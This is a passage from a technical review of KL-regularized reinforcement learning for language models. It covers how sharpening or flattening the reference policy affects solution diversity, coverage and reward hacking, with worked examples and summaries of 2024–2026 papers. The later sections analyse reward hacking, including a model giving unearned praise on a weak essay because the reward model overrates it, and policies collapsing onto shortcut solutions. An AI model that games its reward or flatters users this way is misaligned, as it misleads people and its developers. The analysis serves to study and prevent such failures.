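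When β is large, the penalty gives a stronger guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference, because the reward can change the odds between two responses only slightly. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can change them by a factor of at most 2.7 at β = 1, so the policy stays about as diverse as the reference. At β = 0.1, the limit is 22,000. But if the reference is sharp, a policy that stays close to it is also sharp.

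### The penalty on tasks with many correct answers

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested these ideas on problems with several known solutions. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, and for each response a program checks both whether it is correct and which solution it found. In graph coloring and PantryPlan, a meal-planning task, different modes are different answers. In MathIR, an algebra task, they are different routes to the same answer, so the benchmark can also detect a collapse of strategy that a check of the final answer would miss.

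Their main measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions:

$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution c. If all correct responses are the same, D is 0, and an even split among m solutions gives 1 − 1/m. For two answers with odds of 15 to 1, D is 0.12. Sharpening the reference to α = 2 lowers it to 0.009, and flattening it to α = 0.5 raises it to 0.33.

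Training on verifiable rewards lowered D for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and the five tasks. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

The outputs of commercial models are also highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved a set of graph-coloring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. This is consistent with collapse during reinforcement learning, but there was no earlier version of the model to compare it with, so fine-tuning could equally be the cause.

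D'Aliberti and colleagues tested how much diversity a KL penalty preserves by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr.GRPO at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using the initial model as the reference. They compared these runs with Re:Dr, their own method, which has no KL penalty. Re:Dr saves one correct example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on the saved examples with equal weight.

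| Task | Method | D | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Re:Dr | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Re:Dr | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the initial model had a D of 0.91, about as diverse as an even split among 11 solutions. Training without a penalty reduced D to zero, while the strong penalty preserved all of the diversity with no loss of correctness relative to Re:Dr. On MathIR, the same penalty provided very little diversity, and the model solved only about a quarter as many problems as Re:Dr.

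A formula from Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests why the cost differed. If the reference answers a problem correctly with probability A, and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy's accuracy is

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At β = 0.3, the optimal policy raises a reference accuracy of 10% to 76%, but raises one of 0.1% to only 2.7%. At 2.7%, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 20%. MathIR is hard for these models. Even the much larger Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@8 of only 22.7% on it before training. A penalty strong enough to preserve the reference's variety can therefore also keep accuracy low on problems the reference rarely solves.

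Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy and calculating β from it. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. A single β for a whole training set therefore sets a different target accuracy for each problem.

The sweep also shows that the optimum doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity. With a binary reward, the odds between correct solutions at the optimum are the same for every positive β, so D should not depend on β. In the experiments, however, a larger β preserved more diversity on average across three tasks. The reference's preferences explain which solutions start with an advantage, but some other process must be increasing that advantage when the penalty is weak.

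### Expected reward favors the early leader

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the extra concentration to the way training on expected reward proceeds. A response influences an update only when the model samples it, so popular answers get more reinforcement than equally good rare ones. In an idealized model that chooses directly among a few outcomes, with no KL penalty, the log-odds change at the rate

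$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more likely one has the larger product, so its lead grows.

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 30% and 10% for two correct answers and 60% for a wrong one. Under the equation above, the odds between the correct answers grow from 3 to 1 to 8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90%, 24 to 1 at 99% and 74 to 1 at 99.9%. The tilted optimum would keep them at 3 to 1. Sharpening the reference to about α = 2.9 would change these odds as much as training to 99% accuracy does.

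For equally rewarded answers, the paper goes too far in describing the divergence as exponential and collapse as inevitable. As errors disappear, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero, so the odds keep growing, but more and more slowly. The paper also states that the result holds regardless of KL regularization, but its equation has no KL term. With a positive β, the penalty pulls the odds back toward the reference's with a strength proportional to β. This fits the sweep, where weak penalties failed to preserve diversity that the exact optimum would have kept.

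The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, which the algorithm estimates from a group of samples. If five of eight responses give correct answer A and one gives correct answer B, each A response gets a reward of 8/5 and the B response gets 8, so each answer gets a total reward of 8. In a two-dimensional grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO converged on one region, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for ordinary GRPO.

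Without a KL penalty, this method's target probabilities are proportional to the rewards and don't depend on the reference. In the four-response example, the exploit would get 50%. The method also cannot give extra credit to an answer that never appears in a group. Re:Dr is less vulnerable to this because it keeps rehearsing a solution even after the policy has stopped producing it. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that rehearsing solutions equally, rather than in proportion to how often the model found them, produced about 0.3 more solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no detectable change in correctness.

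### Sampling noise can pick a winner

Random variation in training can also reduce diversity, even when no answer has an advantage. Suppose a policy splits its probability evenly between two answers, and a noisy update moves the first answer to either 60% or 40% with equal chances. The first answer's average probability is still 50%, but the policy's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Later updates may reverse the change, but on average entropy continues to fall.

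*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models that train repeatedly on their own samples with the same reward for every response. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each update, which may not be true of a large network. Entropy did fall in the paper's experiments, even when every response received a reward of −1, which penalizes likely responses most often.

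Noise could explain why the model in the number task didn't always settle on "1". The reference makes one answer the most likely at first, but a run of chance updates can make another more likely, and reinforcement then widens the gap.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

Dymetman argues that a small β favors collapse when a network cannot represent the tilted policy. As β approaches zero, the ideal target becomes the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong responses removed and the relative odds of the rest unchanged. To match it, a network must adjust its probabilities at every branching point so that all the correct responses keep their proportions, which is much harder than memorizing one correct response.

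The objective can favor repeating a memorized response over giving varied answers. For example, suppose one policy always gives the same correct answer, which has a probability of 10% under the reference, so its KL from the reference is 2.3. A second policy gives varied answers, is right 97% of the time, and has a KL of 1.0. The first policy's expected reward is 0.03 higher and its KL penalty is 1.3β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below about 0.023.

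Dymetman demonstrates the mechanism with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy's choice of each token could depend only on the previous one, so it could not compare the last token with the first. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which copying cannot produce.

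Another policy with the same limitation came much closer to the filtered model's distribution, but it was correct only 39% of the time. For this restricted model, high accuracy required giving up variety. Large language models can look back at every earlier token, so the example provides little evidence of how often they face the same conflict. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction. In the same toy problem, training at a small β also led to collapse when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, which suggests that the training process was responsible.

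### Entropy can fall because answers improve

Some of the variety that training removes consists only of wrong answers, as Karouzos and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues separate this harmless loss from mode collapse by splitting a policy's entropy into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\,H(\pi^+) + (1-\rho)\,H(\pi^-)$$

Here ρ is the accuracy, π⁺ and π⁻ are the policy's distributions over correct and incorrect responses, and h(ρ) is the entropy of the split between correct and incorrect, which is at most 0.69 nats. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 2 nats and incorrect ones 6 nats. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, total entropy falls from 5.4 to 2.7 nats, even though correct responses are as varied as before. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a fall in total entropy alone is poor evidence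 of mode collapse.

This can't explain the ModeBench results, because D compares only correct responses. For the algorithms without replay, average D fell by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51% to 65% in two larger ones, so the models lost correct solutions as well as mistakes.

The same decomposition suggests a more selective penalty. Ordinary KL regularization penalizes a policy for moving probability from incorrect responses to correct ones, which is the purpose of training. Huang and colleagues' conditional KL penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct responses, KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺). For each correct response in a group, they compute log(π/π_ref), subtract the average over the correct responses, and penalize the difference, so the penalty is zero if every correct response doubles in probability.

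When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on mathematics problems with each penalty, a conditional KL coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct responses as an ordinary KL coefficient of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. On Apex2025, a much harder problem set, the model trained with no penalty collapsed severely, and conditional KL generalized better than ordinary KL.

With a binary reward, conditional KL ideally produces the filtered model, which has perfect accuracy and keeps the reference's odds among correct answers. Conditional KL therefore protects against the extra sharpening that training adds, whereas MARA also removes the preferences already in the reference. If the reference favors one correct answer over another by 15 to 1, conditional KL keeps the policy at those odds. If a developer first sharpens the reference to α = 2, the odds become 225 to 1, and conditional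 KL preserves those instead.

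## What a sharp reference does to coverage and learning

Training on a model's own samples can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If the reference rarely gives a good response, a policy that starts from it may take a very long time to learn that response. Sharpening the reference changes how many samples the policy needs to learn it, and can also affect how much progress each training step makes.

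### The coverage coefficient

When only one response is good, its probability under the reference is a sufficient measure of coverage. A target policy that spreads its probability over several responses needs a more general measure. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the expected ratio of the target's probability to the reference's, with responses drawn from the target π:

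$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

This coverage coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical. It grows when the reference rarely produces responses that the target often gives, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. For a target that always gives the same response y, it is 1/π_ref(y), the average number of draws from the reference until y appears. For the tilted policy, it is 1 plus the CV² from the error bound for soft best-of-N.

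The table gives the coefficient for the earlier example, in which the reference assigns 60% probability to a common good answer, 10% to a rare good answer, 29% to a poor answer and 1% to an exploit.

| Target | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer only | 2.23 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Rare good answer only | 5.5 | 10 | 45 |
| Even split between the two good answers | 1.9 | 2.9 | 11.7 |
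| Either good answer, in the tempered reference's proportions | 1.59 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| Exploit only | 17 | 100 | 4,542 |

Sharpening helps if the common answer is the only target, or if any good answer will do. It makes an even split between the two good answers much harder to reach, because the rare one takes about 45 draws to find instead of 10. The exploit also becomes harder to find.

These effects don't cancel out over a set of prompts. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% on half the prompts and 10% on the other half, and the other answers are as in the example. Sharpening to α = 2 raises average single-attempt accuracy from 35% to 41%. But the average number of draws needed to find a correct answer rises from 5.8 to 23, because the hard prompts dominate that average. A developer who looks only at single-attempt accuracy would conclude that the sharper reference is better.

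### Sharpening as self-improvement

Huang, Block and colleagues use coverage to explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside feedback. Such training cannot add information that the model lacks, but it can make the model's best responses easier to obtain, provided the model recognizes good responses more reliably than it produces them. Their theory scores each response by the log-probability the model gives to the whole response, so the target is the single most likely response, y\*.

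Finding the most likely response, y\*, can be hard even though scoring a given response is easy. In Karan and Du's two-token example, greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, misses y\*. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds y\* when its probability exceeds one half. That condition holds for the example's power distribution at α = 2, so greedy decoding would succeed on a model trained to match that distribution.

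Their coverage condition is that the following average over prompts should not be too large:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples from the base model and computes their likelihoods needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail. A simple method comes close to this limit by drawing about C_cov/ε responses for each of about 1/ε prompts, keeping the most likely response to each, and fine-tuning the model on those responses. Choosing the number of draws separately for each prompt reduces the 1/ε² factor to 1/ε.

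The other method is KL-regularized reinforcement learning with log π_base as the reward. Its optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, which needs a large α to separate responses with similar probabilities. If the most likely response is only 10% more likely than the runner-up, odds of 9 to 1 between them require α ≈ 23, or β ≈ 0.045. Selecting the most likely of N samples avoids this problem because it picks the more likely of the two whenever both appear.

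Reinforcement learning may have an advantage when coverage is poor. The lower bound applies to methods that sample only from the base model, whereas an online learner samples from a policy that changes during training. Huang and colleagues show that an exploration bonus can replace the coverage condition with a condition on the structure of the model class. In favorable cases, the learner can generalize from the responses it has sampled to others it has not, but in the worst case exploration gives no advantage.

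C_cov can be very large for long responses. If y\* has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1, its probability is e⁻²⁰, and finding it takes about 485 million draws on average. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which any response close enough to the most likely one counts as a success. These versions require much less coverage.

The theory explains how to reach likely responses, but not whether those responses are correct. In tests with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH problem set, correct responses had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, which supports sharpening on tasks of that kind. But high likelihood can stop indicating correctness when training increases likelihood too far, as with Mittal and colleagues' short, high-likelihood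 responses.

### Penalties that grow as the reference narrows

A sharp reference can also make the KL penalty so steep that training stalls. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* worked out this problem for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous and whose policies are usually Gaussian. If the policy has mean μ and variance σ², and the reference has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the KL divergence is

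$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

The policy's gradient contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where a is the sampled action and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference's mean and variance. Raising a Gaussian reference to the power α divides its variance by α, so sharpening multiplies this term by α. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* proves that the gradient grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero. For an action 0.5 away from the reference's mean, the term is 50 at a variance of 0.01 and 500 at 0.001, before multiplying by the KL coefficient. These were the largest and smallest variances in the experiment that kept the reference's average action fixed. Smaller ones caused numerical overflow.

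This problem is milder for language models. If we ignore normalization, sharpening to α = 2 only doubles the part of the penalty that depends on the reference. This can discourage exploration, but the gradient doesn't explode at moderate values of α.

Where the reference is sharp also matters. The robots' reference policies were neural networks fitted to expert demonstrations, and they were sharpest in situations far from any demonstration, where their suggested actions were often poor. Setting a minimum variance limited the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulled the policy toward those poor actions.

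A Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes more uncertain away from its data, worked much better. In a door-opening task, all the references had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variances. Policies trained with the neural networks' variances succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variances succeeded nearly 100% of the time. One global α cannot make this kind of correction because it sharpens or flattens the reference everywhere.

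### Coverage can collapse during training

Good coverage at the start of training does not guarantee that a policy will find the best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that coverage can get exponentially worse during training while the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. Their measure, response coverage, is the average over prompts of one divided by the current policy's probability of giving any optimal response.

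Their example has one prompt and three groups of responses:

| | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-best response | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε wrong responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Here ε is how far the final policy's average reward may fall below the maximum. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, trains the policy. Each step changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. At ε = 1/64, the average reward starts at 0.484. The best response has a probability of 1/6 and an advantage of 0.516, and the near-best response has a probability of 1/3 and an advantage of 0.469. The near-best response's logit therefore rises 1.8 times as fast, even though its reward is lower.

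The wrong responses are individually rare, so their logits hardly move. They lose probability mainly because the near-best response's logit rises, which lowers the best response's probability too. By the time the wrong responses have almost disappeared, the best response may be so rare that it barely affects the gradient, in which case training stalls just below the maximum reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best response's probability must fall to around exp(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy can settle within ε of the maximum. For ε = 0.0001, their explicit constants imply that this probability drops below one in 10 billion at some point, and that training takes at least 57 billion steps at the largest step size the theorem allows. Best-of-N would find the same response in six draws on average. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise causes neither the drop nor the long training.

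The guarantee is much weaker at ordinary levels of accuracy. At ε = 0.001, the best response's probability must fall below about one in 390, and at ε = 0.01 the bound hardly restricts anything. The theorem shows that REINFORCE can fail badly from a good starting point, but not that typical training runs do.

A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. Ending within ε of the maximum requires β to be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.02 at ε = 0.01. A penalty this weak counteracts the collapse strongly only after the best response has become very rare.

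The effect of sharpening the starting policy depends on how probability is spread over the wrong responses. Huang and colleagues also simulated a variant in which the best response starts with probability 1/16, the near-best response has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 1/3, and 100 wrong responses share the remaining 60%. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing (α = 2) nearly halves the best response's share, to 3.3%, but also cuts the wrong responses' combined share to 3%. The collapse comes from moving probability away from the wrong responses, so it would probably be milder from the sharpened start. If a single wrong response held the whole 60%, sharpening would instead raise its share to 76% and leave the best response with 0.8%.

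### What resetting the reference changes

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the current policy. Each round's target is then close to its starting point, but the small improvements add up. If every round reached its target exactly, the best response would become more likely each time. In the simulated variant, β was 1.28 with resets and 0.042 with a fixed reference. If the reference were fixed at β = 1.28, the optimal policy's average reward would be only 0.47.

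| Method | Gradient steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, β = 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps, β = 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps, β = 1.28 | 520 |

About 30 exact rounds at β = 1.28 have the same optimum as a single round at β = 0.042. Resets therefore help here by keeping the best response common enough during training for the policy to learn from it.

The main theorem allows each round to miss its target slightly. After T rounds, the policy's average reward is within β log(2C₀)/T of the maximum, where C₀ is the base model's response coverage. On most prompts (at least 76% for T = 30), the policy also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model throughout training. But with T = 30 and C₀ = 16, the theorem allows a KL divergence from each round's target of only up to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The simulation with resets every 10 steps suggests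 that training can work with much larger errors.

Huang and colleagues prove that in PPO-style training with resets, the number of gradient steps grows polynomially with the required accuracy instead of exponentially. Their proof assumes that the model has fixed features and that the reward is linear in them, and it treats each response as a single unit. Real language models don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. Some developers already use resets, including in DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, and the Kimi K2 training method compares each new policy with the current one. However, many training recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch or omit the KL penalty, so they may not get the theoretical benefit.

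The reward's total weight grows with every round, so a policy can end up far from the original model even though each step is small. This is an advantage if the reward is correct, which the theory assumes.

### Widening the reference selectively

Another way to improve coverage is to change the distribution that the penalty anchors the policy to. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the reference by a guide function q(y), which gives the optimum

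$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is equivalent to adding β log q(y) to the reward. Tempering is the special case q = π_ref^(α−1). Their most successful guide instead multiplies together a factor for each token:

$$q_t = 1 + \gamma\,\max(0,\,H_t - \tau)$$

H_t is the entropy of the policy's next-token prediction, and the main experiments used γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2. A token with an entropy of 2.2 nats contributes a factor of 1.3, and ten such tokens multiply the response's weight by almost 14. This guide therefore gives more weight to responses with uncertain tokens, which counteracts the power distribution's bias toward confident continuations.

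The guide is less targeted than it may seem. H_t depends only on the text before the token, so every option at a branching point gets the same factor. The guide favors responses that pass through more uncertain points. A toy example in *SAGE* gives a rare answer a factor of 121 and a common answer a factor of 1, but it assigns their first tokens different entropies. By the paper's own definition, the two entropies should be equal, because both tokens follow the same prompt.

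The factors are never below 1, so the guide may also reward long, uncertain text. With the KL coefficient of 0.05, each token at 2.2 nats adds about 0.013 to the reward. At the exact optimum, 77 such tokens would add more to the reward than a correct answer.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over three test sets:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
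|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with the forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with the SAGE guide | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The gains over ordinary GRPO are small, and many of the differences on individual test sets are within the variation between random seeds. Lee and colleagues also chose γ and τ using AMC23, one of the three test sets. In that search, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the chosen τ lowered pass@1 from 43.3% to 37.5%, so too much widening hurts single-attempt accuracy. The guide may recover unusual methods, since proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3% of correct solutions to AIME competition problems, compared with 0.8% after ordinary GRPO.

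*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents RAPO, a method that replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL and flattens the reference by raising it to a power that depends on the reward. One version uses an exponent of about 0.45 for wrong responses and 0.83 for correct ones, so it flattens the reference more for wrong responses.

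Applying this rule to whole responses would give wrong responses more weight relative to correct ones, because raising a probability to a smaller power makes it larger. In the four-response example, with the exploit counted as correct, the poor answer's share of the reference would rise from 29% to 41%. The implementation avoids this by normalizing over the vocabulary at each token, which flattens the next-token predictions along a wrong response.

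Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and measured pass@1024 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They also tested the forward KL without flattening, which isolates the effect of the exponent.

| Method | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with the reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL, original reference | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
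| Forward KL, flattened reference | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

Flattening helped in one of the four comparisons and hurt in the other three. Each test has only about 30 problems, so these results don't establish whether flattening is useful. The forward KL has somewhat better support, though it lowered the 7B model's score on the 2024 problems. Deng and colleagues report that RAPO's advantage shrinks when the model has few attempts.

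The main objection to both methods is that they weaken the penalty on bad responses as well as on rare good ones. When a token is a thousand times less likely under the reference than under the policy, the usual estimate of the reverse KL is about 5.9. RAPO's estimate is 0.99, and it never exceeds 1 however unlikely the token is under the reference. Deng and colleagues intend this limit to let the policy explore freely, but it also applies to exploits and gibberish.

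Lee and colleagues criticize the forward KL on similar grounds, arguing that it gives probability to responses that earn no reward. In their own experiment, however, the forward KL matched ordinary GRPO on pass@1 and beat it on pass@256, so this problem did not show up in the results. They also warn against removing the penalty, because doing so raised the training reward but lowered both test scores.

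Their guide has a related weakness, which is that it does not use the reward. In the four-response example with β = 0.5, a guide that multiplies the weights of both rare responses by 4 raises the rare good answer's probability from 12% to 30%, but it also raises the exploit's from 9% to 22%, and the average true reward falls from 0.86 to 0.75. If the reward correctly gave the exploit 0, the same guide would raise the rare good answer from 14% to 38% and leave the exploit at 0.5%. SAGE and RAPO were both developed on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, where the reward is usually close to correct, so their results provide little evidence about how a wider reference behaves with a learned reward model.

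## When a sharper reference prevents reward hacking and when it worsens it

Sharpening the reference policy suppresses exploits that are unlikely under it and promotes likely ones. An inequality between an exploit's reward and its probability determines which happens. Both kinds of exploit seem to occur in practice, so whether sharpening reduces or worsens reward hacking depends on the reward model and the task.

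### The exploit threshold

Let e be an exploit and h an honest answer to the same prompt. At the tempered optimum, the exploit is the more likely of the two when

$$r(e) - r(h) \;>\; \alpha\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)}$$

The left side is the exploit's proxy advantage, and the right side is the threshold it has to exceed.

In the earlier example with a rare exploit, β was 0.5 and the exploit's proxy reward was 1 point higher than that of either good answer. The common good answer was 60 times as likely as the exploit under the reference, and log 60 is 4.09, so the threshold at α = 1 was 2.05. Flattening to α = 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1.02, just above the exploit's 1-point advantage, and sharpening to α = 2 raises it to 4.09. The rare good answer was only ten times as likely as the exploit, so the exploit overtakes it at any α below 0.87.

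The threshold depends only on the product αβ, so doubling the KL coefficient raises it as much as doubling α. The resulting policies differ, though. With α = 1 and β = 1, the exploit gets 3.3% of the probability and the rare good answer gets 12.0%. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, they get 0.2% and 2.6%. Sharpening suppresses the exploit more, but it also removes more variety.

If the exploit is more likely than the honest answer under the reference, the logarithm is negative and so is the threshold. The exploit is then more likely than the honest answer under the optimized policy too, even if its proxy reward is slightly lower, and sharpening the reference increases the ratio between their probabilities.

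### An exploit the reference already favors

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak essay. The reference gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 to two good answers, 0.20 to a poor one and 0.40 to unearned praise, which the reward model slightly overrates. The proxy rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1.2, and only the good answers have a true reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policies are:

| | Reference, before any reward | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
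|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 30% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 26.2% |
| Second good answer | 10% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Poor answer | 20% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Likely exploit | 40% | 50.5% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Average true reward | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Of the three references here, only the flattened one makes the policy better than it was before alignment. Sharpening raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so a developer who watches only the proxy would think sharpening was helping.

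A stronger KL penalty (larger β) reduces the exploit's share, but never below the 40% it has under the reference policy. The exploit has the highest proxy reward, so tilting by the reward can only raise its share. Sharpening the reference raises that share even without a reward, to 53% at α = 2.

Sharpening can also favor an exploit that is rare overall, because the threshold compares individual responses, and an honest answer may have many wordings while the exploit is a single stock phrase. Suppose honest answers have a total probability of 50%, split evenly among 1,000 wordings, and the stock phrase has a probability of 1%. Before any reward is applied, honest answers are 50 times as common as the phrase without sharpening, but only 2.5 times as common at α = 2. At α = 3, the phrase is eight times as common as all the honest answers together. To predict the effect of sharpening, a developer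 therefore needs to know how likely an exploit is compared with individual honest responses, which is harder to judge than how often the model hacks.

### Shortcuts that cost little KL

A policy can adopt an exploit that is already likely under the reference with only a small increase in KL divergence. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *ARMOR*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked and then fell.

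They then returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and resumed training with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The three smaller coefficients only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the policy also stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Their explanation is that the reverse KL lets a policy collapse onto a narrow set of "shortcut" solutions if the reference already produces them. If shortcuts make up 40% of the reference's responses, a policy that produces only shortcuts, in the same relative proportions, has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.09 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. Their measurements fit this explanation. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when a policy drops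 responses that the reference still gives.

Sharpening would reduce the KL penalty for such a collapse even further if the shortcuts were the reference's most likely responses. In the essay example, always giving unearned praise has a KL of 0.92 nats from the original reference and 0.63 nats from the reference at α = 2. The hacks on the countdown task, which reused many of the reference's tokens and patterns, may be another such case.

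Huang and colleagues distinguish their result from classical reward hacking because the answer check was equally accurate in training and validation. The policy had learned solution patterns that worked on the training problems but didn't generalize. But the KL penalty for adopting a pattern doesn't depend on why the pattern is bad, so the calculation applies to both reward hacking and poor generalization.

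Their remedy, ARMOR, adds a correct response from the reference to each group of training samples and optimizes a mixture of the policy and the reference. In their experiments, this prevented the decline and let accuracy keep improving. The method depends on checking which responses are correct, which a flawed reward model cannot do reliably.

### Removing the reference altogether

If sharpening promotes likely exploits, flattening might seem safer. The extreme case is a uniform reference, with α = 0. For M possible responses,

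$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \log M - H(\pi)$$

so a KL penalty against a uniform reference is the same as a bonus for entropy. Training with a reward and an entropy bonus but no reference model is called maximum-entropy RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested a version of this method that divides the entropy term by response length. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

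The 1B model overoptimized the reward at every entropy coefficient when the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, although KL-regularized training worked well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the well-behaved runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning, but a run with no entropy bonus also won about 50%, so the lower learning rate probably accounts for most of the improvement. None of the 2.8B runs beat the model they started from, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

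Entropy rose in the overoptimized runs and fell in the successful ones, as the threshold predicts when exploits are numerous and individually unlikely. A uniform reference assigns these exploits the same probability as any other response, and an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading out among them. The results are weaker evidence about mild flattening, such as α = 0.8, because the experiments did not include it.

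Çağatan and Akgün also tried the reverse by penalizing entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the 1B model, even at the higher learning rate. With the 2.8B model, the penalty was either so strong that learning stalled or so weak that the model overoptimized anyway. An entropy penalty concentrates the policy on whatever outputs it currently makes most likely, which may be an exploit, whereas a sharp reference pulls it toward a distribution that doesn't change with the policy.

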